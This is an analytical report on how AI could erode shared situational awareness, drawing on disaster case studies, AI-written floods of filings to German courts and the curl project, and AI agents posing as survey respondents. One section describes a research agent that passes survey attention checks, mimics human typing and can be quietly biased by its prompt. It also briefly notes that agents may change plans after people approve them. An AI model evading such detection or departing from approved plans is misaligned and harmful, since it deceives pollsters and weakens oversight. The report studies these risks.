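# How advanced AI could degrade shared situational awareness and human coordination

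## What shared situational awareness is and why joint action depends on it

Shared situational awareness is the overlap in what several people or institutions know about a situation they must handle together. A fire service, a police force and a hospital need it when they respond to an explosion. So do the companies, regulators and software maintainers who have to close the same security hole. Researchers first studied the awareness of single pilots and soldiers, and later extended the idea to crews, command posts and groups of agencies. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now affect shared awareness because institutions use AI systems to sort, summarise and pass on information, and anyone can use similar systems to produce text, images and requests at very little cost. Whether this could weaken human coordination depends on what shared awareness consists of and how a group moves from a warning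 to a joint decision.

### From one person's awareness to a group's

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, apply these levels to floods. At the first level, a duty officer has the water readings and the list of closed roads. At the second, she works out which people and systems the water affects. At the third, she foresees that the water will reach a hospital, or that damaged roads will delay rescue teams. An officer can have every reading and still fail at the second or third level.

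*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee's review of research on people who work alongside AI systems, also starts from Endsley's definition. It cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from military aviation and other fields, where awareness predicted performance. This is broad support for the link, but the number of studies does not show how large the effect is.

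The committee uses two definitions for groups. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. By this standard, a team fails if three members know a vital fact but the fourth, who needs it, does not. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the matters that several of them need to know about. For example, a paramedic and a fire commander must both know where the danger zone ends, but only the commander needs to know the water pressure in the hoses. The committee cites studies in which each kind of awareness predicted how well teams performed.

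One benefit of shared situational awareness is that people can coordinate without talking. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, attributes this to shared mental models, the common expectations that colleagues build up by training and working together. These expectations help them recognise the type of situation and adjust to one another. Without them, people must talk everything through, and in an emergency they may lack the time or a working communication channel.

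The vocabulary of the field is crowded. *Cognition in crisis management teams* (2020), a comparison of definitions, opens with abbreviations for nine neighbouring ideas. One of them, distributed situation awareness, fits large institutions especially well. It starts from the observation that nobody holds the whole picture: in Pak and Mostafavi's example a mapping specialist sees water rising near a substation, field crews report washed-out roads, and a regional centre tracks how full the shelters are. The group becomes aware of its situation only when these pieces come together. Researchers can measure this fairly well in a team whose information needs they can list beforehand. For a dozen agencies, let alone a whole public, no such list exists, and the concept becomes more of an analogy. (The "situational awareness" of an AI model about itself, such as its ability to tell that someone is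 testing it, is a different subject.)

### The same data, different meanings

Disaster agencies try to create shared awareness with a common operating picture, usually a map with a checklist of what is known about the incident and the response. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) says this picture should give people on and off the scene the same information, including where resources are and which requests for help are still open. Wolbers and Boersma, in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (2013), object that this approach treats the picture as a warehouse from which everyone collects what they need. They observed ten disaster exercises in the Netherlands in which police, fire, medical and municipal officers met in a field command centre, then interviewed eight of the officers about what they had been thinking.

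In one exercise, gas was leaking in a block of flats. The fire officer wanted a safety zone of 500 metres because he had once seen how far debris flew in an explosion in Amsterdam. The police officer didn't have enough people to close all the side roads in a zone that large, which also included a school and a railway line. The Amsterdam site turned out to have been much more open, whereas the buildings around these flats would stop flying debris. In a similar exercise a day later, a police officer with expertise in explosives expected damage within 25 to 50 metres, and the group chose a zone of 100 metres, which covers one twenty-fifth of the area of a 500-metre zone. Both groups had the same kind of report, but the officers interpreted it differently.

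In another exercise, a fishing boat was under a toxic cloud. The fire officer thought a screen of water would give the team all the time it needed. The medical officer had ambulance crews on the boat and wanted everyone off at once, even if her staff could not first sort the injured by urgency. In a third exercise, a gunman held pupils hostage in a school, and the medical officer asked how old they were. He got no useful answer, since his colleagues needed only the number of children. He needed their ages to work out which hospitals could take them, because five eleven-year-olds are much harder to place than five seventeen-year-olds.

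These cases are small and fictional, and Wolbers and Boersma chose them because the disagreements were easy to see. They also found similar disputes in official reports on real incidents. In 2010, for example, police and fire officers disagreed over when to close a smoke-covered highway. Treurniet, a Dutch crisis-management researcher, similarly argues that a group has to pass on facts, translate their meaning between the front line and distant offices, and reconcile the two sides' interests.

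Faster analysis does not by itself create shared awareness. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that AI may even make people's understanding of a situation diverge faster. In his scenario, an adversary closes off a stretch of sea, and military staffs ask an AI system for the best response before they have agreed on what they want to achieve. The system may return a technically sound plan built on the assumptions of a single service, which the other services then misread. Farnell's article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but it describes the same mechanism as the Dutch exercises, at a higher tempo. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises a further difficulty with AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. An agent can change its plan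 after people have agreed to it, and a software update can change the agent. People may then feel well informed when they have effectively lost oversight. This argument is also theoretical and still needs testing.

### Common knowledge and the decision to act

Two agencies that interpret a warning the same way may still fail to act, because each also has to expect the other to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* recounts David Hume's argument that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

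Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge because it requires only that everyone knows the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may believe that no one else knows. If one of them says it aloud, they all learn that the others know too.

Suppose two agencies, A and B, receive an alert that calls for a joint response. If both respond, each gains 4. An agency that responds alone loses 6, because it uses staff and money on a problem it cannot contain by itself. An agency that does not respond gets 0.

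| | B responds | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A responds** | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 6, B gets 0 |
| **A stays out** | A gets 0, B loses 6 | both get 0 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B responding. If A responds, its expected value is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6. If A stays out, it gets 0. Responding therefore has the higher expected value only if *p* is above 0.6.

Suppose both agencies privately believe the alert. A does not know whether B trusts it, and puts the chance at one half. B will not respond to an alert it distrusts, so *p* is at most 0.5, and A would lose at least 1 on average by responding. A therefore stays out, and B stays out for the same reason. Each gets 0 instead of the 4 it could have had, even though both believed the alert.

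Learning more about B's opinion may not be enough. Suppose A becomes 90 per cent sure that B trusts the alert, but thinks that even then there is only a 60 per cent chance that B will count on A. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and A still stays out. A's doubt is now mainly about whether B will count on it, rather than whether B trusts the alert. A conference call on which each agency hears the other confirm the alert and commit its teams would settle both doubts. But the call would not guarantee that they act, because if each agency still expects the other to stay out, staying out is the best choice for both, however well they understand the alert.

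The threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from joint action and *L* is the loss from acting alone. Raising a lone responder's loss from 6 to 12 would therefore raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. Institutions can lower it. A legal duty to respond, with a penalty of 2 for staying out, would reduce it to 0.4. Real agencies have such duties, and they telephone each other and remember who let them down last time. The example omits these factors, so it probably overstates how easily doubt stops a well-practised partnership. It better describes strangers or partners whose usual channels have failed.

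*contra common knowledge*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, raises a more basic objection. It argues that common knowledge in the strict sense never occurs in the real world, because many people miss even a prominently displayed announcement and everybody knows this. The post also questions whether common knowledge matters as much as people usually claim. Both points may be right, but they don't solve the two agencies' problem. The agencies need an expectation above 0.6, not an endless chain of certainty, and anything that pulls it below that figure stops them from acting. Fabricated evidence could do this without deceiving anyone, if each agency suspects that the other will mistake a genuine alert for a fake.

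### Four abilities, and how far a strain reaches

Joint action therefore requires institutions to gather information, keep it, interpret it together and act on it. Two disasters in which AI played no reported part show how differently these abilities can fail.

When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005, the federal government had less trouble gathering information than interpreting it and then getting correct reports to people with the power to act. *Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the storm, reconstructs what reached the federal operations centre in Washington. At 9 a.m. an adviser in the city wrote that people were trapped in attics. At 10:41 a transport security briefing mentioned a broken levee, and at 12:51 p.m. the Coast Guard reported a breach. Yet the centre's 5 p.m. situation report stated that, according to preliminary reports,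 the levees had not been breached. The investigators found only one source for that view, a hedged remark by the governor on a conference call around noon. The secretary of homeland security went to bed believing the levees had held. From 6:35 that evening the centre sent out accurate bulletins, but many recipients appear not to have read them. Recipients generally gave more weight to the twice-daily situation reports, whose information from FEMA was at least five hours old by design.

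Gathering and keeping information was harder during the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025. According to the summary of a consultants' review that Los Angeles County published, high winds grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., and commanders lost much of their view of the fire. Field staff recall suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders go out for the foothills of Altadena and as far as La Cañada, but staff at the joint command do not recall this. A May 2026 amendment to the review, McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), describes text messages that a separate investigation had found. Field staff sent them at 11:30 and 11:32 p.m., minutes after a call to the command. The messages name two zones, both already under evacuation orders, and mention neither Altadena nor La Cañada. They narrow the dispute without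 settling what was said on the call, and without them there would be only the two groups' memories to go on.

The review also recommends up-to-date technology for a common operating picture, because old systems had isolated county departments from one another. Newer technology should help departments gather and keep information, but the Dutch exercises give little reason to think it will make them agree on what they see.

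Coordination can continue when one of these abilities is strained. With the aircraft grounded, the commanders in Los Angeles still had the radio, and a call from the field at 2:18 a.m. led them to consider new evacuation areas. Alerts for the district west of Lake Avenue went out at 3:25 a.m. Satellite images suggest that the main fire front crossed the avenue only after 5 a.m., but the first confirmed building fire on that side was at 12:55 a.m. People therefore made up for part of the lost aerial view, but did so late. Even for Katrina, where the misreading is beyond dispute, Senate investigators conceded that nobody may ever know for certain how much that error contributed to the slow federal response.

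Claims about AI have to meet the same standard. A count of machine-written complaints or false images measures pressure on an institution. Showing harm to coordination also requires evidence of whether officials missed or misread something because of that pressure, whether they decided differently or too late, and whether other people or older procedures compensated. The claim that such harm could reinforce itself and become permanent is stronger and needs separate evidence.

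## AI-written submissions that overload agencies, courts and software maintainers

Public agencies, courts and software projects learn much of what they know from the applications, objections, complaints and warnings that outsiders send them. Most of their procedures date from when a long, competent-looking document took many hours to write or required paying a lawyer. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have removed most of that work and expense. People who could never have drafted a legal brief now file them, and courts have to read them.

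### The evidence for flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents, because most can search the web, and counts courts and public consultations as services. In quantitative flooding, the number of requests rises, for instance because a chatbot tells people about a benefit they had never heard of. In qualitative flooding, each request becomes longer or more complicated. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a limit of one complaint per person can hold down the number of complaints but does not stop someone from filing an 80-page one.

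They expect such surges because AI can make it less of a burden for people dealing with the state to find out which rules apply, complete the paperwork and put up with repeated contact with officials. Earlier technology had similar effects on a smaller scale. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent. Companies also have a motive. Claims firms already file compensation claims in bulk for a share of the payout, and AI lets them write more of these for less money.

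To find out whether flooding is happening, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to immigration. For each pairing, such as health services in France, a language model with web access proposed services that might be affected. This gave 2,288 candidates, of which a human reviewer passed on 2,210. Language models then filled in a record for each service and criticised it, for up to five rounds, before the reviewer made the final decision. A case had to meet three criteria:

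- There is a plausible, specific way in which AI makes it cheaper to use the service.
- Official statements, official actions or another good source show that demand changed in a way that fits this mechanism.
- A government source or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, publicly attributes the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, fewer than one candidate in 20. Government officials assert that AI is involved in 58 of them (69 per cent), while only outside sources assert it in the other 26. Easy text generation drives 87 per cent of the cases. Users have a chatbot write the text and handle the rest of the procedure themselves, and the search found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. Schmitz and colleagues classify 76 cases as qualitative and 50 as quantitative, counting 42 as both. Courts and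 legal services account for the most cases, 19. Most users seem to act in good faith, but in Brazil some people applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and in the United States organised groups filed challenges to voter registrations in bulk.

These numbers don't show how common flooding is. The third criterion removed the most candidates, because it excluded any case where nobody had publicly blamed AI, even if demand had surged. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The search may also favour text, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose, but a short online form looks the same whoever fills it in. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about prevalence or about how much of any surge AI caused.

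They argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials are not fully independent, which weakens the argument. They read the same news about AI, and an agency that wants more staff or fewer requests has a reason to repeat it. The only way to judge an attribution is to look at the case behind it, and two of the best-known cases differ in how well the evidence supports the attribution.

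### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over welfare benefits and over health, care and unemployment insurance. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some of these courts attribute a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Official statistics suggest that the 55 per cent figure covers only part of the caseload.

In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) records 66,308 ordinary lawsuits in the social courts in 2025, 9.3 per cent more than in 2024. The news agency dpa-AFX's *Deutlich mehr Verfahren bei Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports a survey of the courts that found almost 74,000 new cases of all kinds. The difference, a little under 7,700, must be urgent applications, in which a person asks for a provisional ruling before the main case is over,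 for example to stop a benefit cut. There were 4,888 urgent applications in 2024, according to the state's series on urgent cases (Justiz NRW, 2026). They therefore rose by about 55 per cent, while total new cases rose by about 13 per cent.

Both figures started from a low point. The state's courts received 8,569 urgent applications in 2016 and 89,384 ordinary lawsuits in 2018, well above the numbers for 2025. The backlog of ordinary lawsuits grew by 4.3 per cent in 2025 but stayed far below its 2018 level. Some courts became faster. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) gives an average case length of 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before, despite a jump in urgent cases in the second half of the year that the court's president thought AI had largely caused.

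The figures for 2026 are much worse. The legal publisher Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year, urgent applications in Lower Saxony rose from 1,495 to 3,083 and ordinary lawsuits rose by 21 per cent. In North Rhine-Westphalia, urgent cases rose from about 1,400 in the first quarter of 2025 to 3,600 in the same quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Germany’s social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026), which cites the German press. That is well above the quarterly average of about 2,100 in 2016, so the courts are no longer less busy than they were earlier in the past decade. Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI* (2026) reports that urgent cases in Bavaria more than doubled in the third quarter.

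AI is a likely contributor to this increase, and probably a large one in 2026, but nobody has measured its share. Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court for Lower Saxony and Bremen, attributes most of the increase to AI. The filings she describes are long and general, say little about the individual's circumstances and often cite rulings that do not exist. These are good signs that a chatbot wrote the text, but the person might have gone to court without one. Other causes also contributed. The German judges' federation attributed the rise in 2025 to disputes over benefits and social insurance. In Sonntagsblatt's *Bayerns Sozialgerichte melden starken Anstieg bei Klagen und Eilanträgen*, the president of Bavaria's higher social court lists an ageing population, economic insecurity and coming changes in the law alongside AI. A spokesman for the higher court in Berlin and Brandenburg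 also mentions tougher benefit sanctions.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), an interview with the daily taz, Federal Social Court president Christine Fuchsloch explains why these courts were hit so hard. Claimants usually pay no court fees and need no lawyer, and they don't have to pay the authority's costs if they lose. Many could not get a lawyer anyway, including one claimant who asked 25 lawyers and was refused by all of them. There are 1,619 specialists in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2026). Fuchsloch says she understands why people in this position upload an official letter to a chatbot and ask whether they could challenge it.

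### Freedom-of-information requests in Australia

Australia's freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask for government documents. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill that would have banned anonymous requests and charged for many others. The health minister, Mark Butler, said that anonymous requests were inundating the government and that he was sure AI or bots had produced many of them. Officials from the Attorney-General's Department then told a Senate hearing that they could not identify a single request from a bot (Johnson, 2025, *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request*).

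The department had better evidence for a lesser claim, that some requests written with AI were hard to process. In an Australian parliamentary committee report, the official Celeste Moran says that some agencies had received such requests. They were often very long and hard to understand, and staff sometimes had to go back to applicants several times to find out what they wanted. Her account fits qualitative flooding, yet Schmitz and colleagues list the case as purely quantitative. Agencies did not have to record whether a request looked AI-generated, so nobody could check the ministers' claim about numbers.

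The committee's report also describes a surge in requests that did overwhelm an agency, evidently without the help of a language model. Requests to eSafety, the online safety regulator, rose almost 24-fold in 2023–24. According to eSafety, many came from a campaign that wanted to divert the regulator's staff from other work, and most came through a website set up after a legal dispute involving eSafety.

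The bill passed the lower house in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026. According to the parliamentary transcript at OpenAustralia (2026), Senator Katy Gallagher said that the bill lacked the votes and that the government remained committed to reform. Schmitz and colleagues at one point name the Australian fee among government responses that "appear effective", but it never came into force.

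The Australian case therefore met the inclusion criteria mainly because officials had blamed AI. The German case has much better evidence, including a measured surge and judges' detailed descriptions of the filings.

### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

An increase of 10 per cent sounds manageable, and often it is. The effect depends on how much spare capacity an office had before. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one clerk who takes requests in the order of arrival. Requests come in at random, and the time each one takes varies at random around a fixed average. Once the queue has settled down, the average time from arrival to completion is

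mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals both counted per day. For a clerk who can handle 100 requests a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 day |
| 95 | 0.2 day |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 105 | no stable value: the backlog grows by 5 a day |

Going from 90 to 99 arrivals a day raises the workload by a tenth but makes the delay ten times as long, because the clerk can catch up after a busy morning only in the gaps between requests, and at 99 arrivals there are hardly any gaps left. Above 100 arrivals, the formula no longer applies. At 105 a day, the office would have 1,250 unfinished requests after 250 working days. If arrivals then fell back to 90, it could clear 10 of them a day and would need another 125 working days to finish.

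Longer requests can cause serious delays, just as additional ones can. If arrivals stay at 90 a day but each request takes 10 per cent longer to read, capacity falls from 100 a day to about 91 and the mean time rises from 0.1 day to 1.1 days.

German courts handle urgent cases first. Suppose the clerk receives 80 ordinary and 10 urgent requests a day, and sets aside any ordinary request when an urgent one arrives. An ordinary request then takes 0.11 day on average. If urgent requests rise from 10 to 19 a day, each still takes little more than 0.01 day, but an ordinary request now takes about 1.2 days. People with ordinary claims wait eleven times as long because others filed more urgent ones. Fuchsloch describes this effect when she says that the main cases lie untouched while judges deal with urgent ones. Her colleague in Bavaria describes what she calls a vicious circle, in which ordinary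 cases slow down and more people file urgent applications because they cannot wait.

A real court has many judges, and its cases differ far more than the model allows, but simple arithmetic still works well on it. At the end of 2025 the courts in North Rhine-Westphalia had 84,702 ordinary lawsuits open and had completed 62,755 during the year. At that rate the backlog amounts to about 16 months of work, which matches the state's average case length according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). The backlog shrank by more than 5,000 in 2024 and grew by about 3,500 in 2025. Roughly three-fifths of this reversal came from additional lawsuits and the rest from a 5 per cent fall in completed cases. Judges may have completed fewer cases because urgent applications took up their time, but the statistics don't record the reason.

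### Effort as a filter

Many institutions could take every request seriously because few people made one. Chatbots make requests easier to write, which brings in both weak and strong claims that some people would not have made before. Suppose a woman thinks an appeal has a 10 per cent chance of winning her €400, an expected value of €40. Writing it would take six hours, which she values at €60, so she doesn't appeal. With a chatbot it would take half an hour, worth €5, so she does. Her neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of winning the same amount, an expected value of €240, but he can't write the appeal himself and a lawyer would charge €300. He wouldn't have appealed before either, but with a chatbot he can.

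Friction, meaning the effort, cost or delay that limits how many people use a procedure, is a poor test of merit because it partly measures how well someone writes and how much free time they have. Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless find that the services in their more serious cases had depended on it. In these services, a successful claim was worth money or forced officials to act, and no rule limited how much anyone could send. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect tax offices and courts to face the highest risk in the near term.

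The same filter operated far outside government. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission that AI has made easy to produce, including insurance claims, grant proposals and scientific papers. He ranks the evidence for each and marks what he could not verify. The evidence varies greatly in quality, and several entries rely on companies that sell protection against the problem they describe.

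Narayanan considers *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters by Cui, Dias and Ye, the best single piece of evidence for how the filter fails. The study examined 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short projects. Before AI, clients could infer from a tailored letter that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared enough to answer it properly. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of hearing back by 3.56 percentage points, or 51 per cent. But clients could now learn much less about an applicant from a tailored letter, and the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the client replied fell by 51 per cent.

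The clients adapted by paying more attention to applicants' previous work, which solved part of their problem but presumably made things harder for newcomers with no work to show. Courts have less freedom to adapt. German social courts have to investigate the facts themselves, so a judge cannot ignore an application just because it reads as if a chatbot wrote it. Hamburg's justice senator, Anna Gallina, says that 80-page applications now arrive where one or two pages would have been enough, and that judges must read them closely because not everything in them is nonsense.

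### Vulnerability reports to curl and Linux

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, relies on strangers to report security flaws. The curl project maintains a free data-transfer tool that runs in a huge number of phones, cars and servers. From 2019 it paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities through a platform called HackerOne. A false report takes little effort to produce with a language model but a lot of effort to refute, because it may describe a plausible attack on a function that exists, with sample code that looks right.

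In a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20 per cent of that year's reports were what he called AI slop, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Many of the other 95 per cent were not written by AI but were honest mistakes or ordinary bugs that posed no danger. The project received only about two reports a week, but each one occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours. Some of these volunteers had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all of that time.

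From May 2025 the project required people to state whether they had used AI, and the team banned those who sent in slop. This did not stop the decline. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the project would stop offering rewards at the end of the month. He wrote that more than 15 per cent of reports had once proved genuine, but fewer than 5 per cent did in 2025. He hoped that without the money, people would have less reason to send in poorly researched claims.

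By then, AI had also helped find real faults. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected errors found with AI-based analysis tools, and the developers fixed about 50 bugs as a result, most of them minor. In spring 2026 Stenberg reported that slop had almost disappeared and that the share of reports describing genuine vulnerabilities had returned to about its old level. But reports were now arriving roughly twice as fast as in 2025. The end of the rewards and the arrival of better models over the same months may both have improved the quality of reports, but the figures are not enough to separate their effects.

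Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have also received more security reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's security mailing list, wrote in spring 2026 that it was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

More accurate reports can mean more work for maintainers. If a project receives 100 reports a year and 5 per cent are genuine, it has five vulnerabilities to repair. If it receives 200 and 15 per cent are genuine, it has thirty. Maintainers can discard a false report after a few hours, but each genuine one requires a fix, a test and a warning to users. Because the flaws existed before anyone reported them, users benefit from the reports, but only if maintainers can repair the flaws before an attacker with the same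 tools finds them. The number of maintainers has not grown as fast as the number of reports.

### Fees, limits, identity checks, forms and AI triage

Institutions can discourage submissions or increase their capacity to handle them. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56 per cent of their cases. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small redesigns in 13. The main options differ in how soon they work and whom they burden.

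| Response | Speed | Effect | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fees** | Fast where a payment system exists, slower where the law must change | Reduce the number of requests, but not their length | Deter poor people most, including those with good claims |
| **Rate limits** | Fast | Stop people who file repeatedly, but not thousands who each file once | Barely affect someone with a single request |
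| **Identity checks** | Fast only where a digital identity system already exists | Make rate limits enforceable and false names harder to use | Exclude people without the right documents and expose whistleblowers |
| **Redesigned forms** | Months for a form, years for a whole service | Limit length and speed up processing | Can help people who write badly, but may cut complicated cases short |
| **AI triage** | Months for a tool that does one step | Increases capacity, if staff can trust the result | Leaves access open, but errors may affect some groups more than others |

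The queue example shows why even modest measures can work. If an office that can handle 100 requests a day receives 99, deterring nine of them cuts the mean time to complete a request from 1 day to 0.1 day. Raising capacity to 110 has almost the same effect. A government under pressure will usually choose to deter people, because it can introduce a fee much sooner than it can rebuild a service.

Fees are also a poor way to screen out weak claims. In the example of the two neighbours, a €30 fee would not deter the woman with the weak claim, because her expected gain of €40 exceeds the fee plus €5 of effort. It would deter someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning €50, whose expected gain is only €30. A fee favours large claims and people with money to spare, and the merit of a claim is only one of several factors. In Germany, the presidents of the higher social courts asked for a €15 charge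 on every urgent application. People who apply because the state has cut their basic income are among the people least able to pay it. According to taz's *Justizministerkonferenz in Hamburg*, the state justice ministers could not agree on the charge because it might also stop justified applications, and they gave a working group until February to make proposals. Only the federal parliament could introduce the fee.

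Digital identity checks would work well against an organised campaign like the one against eSafety, where a few people may be behind many requests. They would do little for the German courts, where claimants mostly give their real names and each have a real dispute. Proof that a sender is human would not help the courts either, though it matters more for online polls. In the Australian case, critics of the bill feared that a ban on anonymous requests would hinder scrutiny of the government. LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms* quotes the head of Transparency International Australia, who said it would have put new barriers in the way of journalists and ordinary citizens. Document requests are one way a society finds out what its government is doing, so restricting them to protect the office that handles them reduces shared awareness.

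Redesigned forms seem a better fit for qualitative flooding. VdK, a German association that represents people in social-law disputes, opposes fees and compulsory lawyers. In Bindra's article *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, VdK representative Holger Lange proposes limiting filings to a few pages, as the European Court of Human Rights does. He has also suggested online forms with clear questions. NRV, an association of German judges, wants assisted digital filing that builds on pilot projects in the civil courts (NRV, 2026). A form with fields for the official decision, the date and the disputed amount would give judges information that most of the long filings lack. It would also help claimants without a chatbot. Larger reforms of this kind would take time because they need new laws and agreement among many offices.

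AI triage is the response to AI-written text that governments have tried most often. Baden-Württemberg plans to test an assistant for organising and summarising long filings in selected social courts. The president of the social court in Potsdam points out that confidentiality is a practical obstacle, because the files contain medical data and the available AI systems are not internal to the courts. A summary may also leave out the one relevant sentence in 80 pages, and a judge who relies on it will not know. If she has to read all 80 pages to check, she saves less time. Triage therefore suits tasks whose results are quick to check, such as finding out whether a cited ruling exists.

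### How serious the harm is so far

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the strain observed so far is moderate, that an operational collapse is unlikely, and that friction will usually contain a surge, as it has after earlier changes in technology. They worry more about the burden this friction places on people who need the service. German figures for 2025 support their view of the strain. Urgent cases rose sharply, but the courts' backlog grew only slightly. *Bürgergeld-Klagewelle durch KI*, which mentions one application of 4,500 pages, reports that open cases at the Federal Social Court fell from 980 to 796.

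The study's time series end in 2025, before urgent applications doubled in several German states, and the figures for 2026 are less reassuring. The policy writer Sam Freedman (2026) reports in *Drowning in slop* that complaints to British employment tribunals rose by 39 per cent in the year to March, and that hearings are being scheduled for 2029. He accepts that AI may not be the only reason. A wait that long does harm, because witnesses forget and small firms close before the case is heard. It is also close to the point in the queue model where the backlog no longer stabilises.

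The claim that friction works is plausible, but Schmitz and colleagues base it mainly on earlier surges and did not measure whether the recent responses succeeded. Their Australian example never took effect, and the German fee is still a proposal. The closest thing to a test is curl, where disclosure rules and bans did not stop the decline. Slop subsided there only after the project had ended its rewards and the models had improved. Friction is also least useful when submissions are good, because a software project that deters accurate reports of security flaws could miss those flaws.

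The benefits are as hard to measure as the harm. Hesse's justice minister calls the success rate of AI-written urgent applications extremely low, but he gives no figure. Fuchsloch says that some of these claimants win additional benefits or avert a cut, though clearly not the majority. The successful claimants used a chatbot because they could not find a lawyer. She also worries about the people who lose, because they tend to blame the court rather than the chatbot that raised their hopes. Courts could settle part of this dispute by publishing how often applicants without a lawyer succeeded before and after 2025. If successful applications have risen along with the total, the old paperwork was deterring people with valid claims, and a fee would do the same.

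## Polls and online debates filled with artificial participants

Courts and agencies hear only from people who contact them. To find out what everyone else thinks, governments commission opinion polls, and politicians and journalists watch what people write online. Both sources are useful only if each answer or comment comes from a separate person, but AI agents can now fill in questionnaires and run social media accounts. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, warn that AI-generated contributions may be harmless individually but together distort what institutions take to be public demand. Officials may also find a distorted poll harder to notice than a flood of messages.

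### An agent that answers surveys

Many surveys recruit from online panels, whose members sign up and earn a small payment for each questionnaire. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested whether an AI agent could pass as a panel member.

His agent has two parts. The first reads the web page, transcribes any video, describes any image and passes the question to the second, a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini. The model plays an invented person with an age, education, income, home state and political party, and keeps a record of that person's earlier answers. The first part then enters the model's answer, with pauses for reading, human-like mouse movements and occasional typing errors. A prompt of about 500 words instructs the model to stay in character but gives no advice on particular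 questions.

Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new invented person each time. On 20 attention checks, the trick questions that survey firms use to catch careless people and simple bots, the agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It also hid abilities that few people have, declining 97.7 per cent of the time when asked to do things such as recite the US Constitution. However, it named 74.8 per cent of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

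To save time, Westwood took these answers straight from the language model, without the part of the agent that types and moves the mouse. He separately showed the whole agent completing a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. The pass rate is therefore good evidence that the agent gives plausible answers, but weaker evidence that it would go undetected by a company that monitors typing.

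Adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to bias the agent. Without it, 86.3 per cent of the invented people named China as America's main military rival. That share fell to 11.7 per cent when the prompt told the agent never to answer in a way that was negative toward China. When Westwood told the agent to favour one party, it still reported each invented person's party accurately, so a pollster who checked the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the bias.

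### How few false answers reverse a lead

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds 510 for one candidate and 490 for the other. If 21 fake respondents join and all choose the candidate who is behind, that candidate leads 511 to 510, although only about 2 per cent of the answers are fake.

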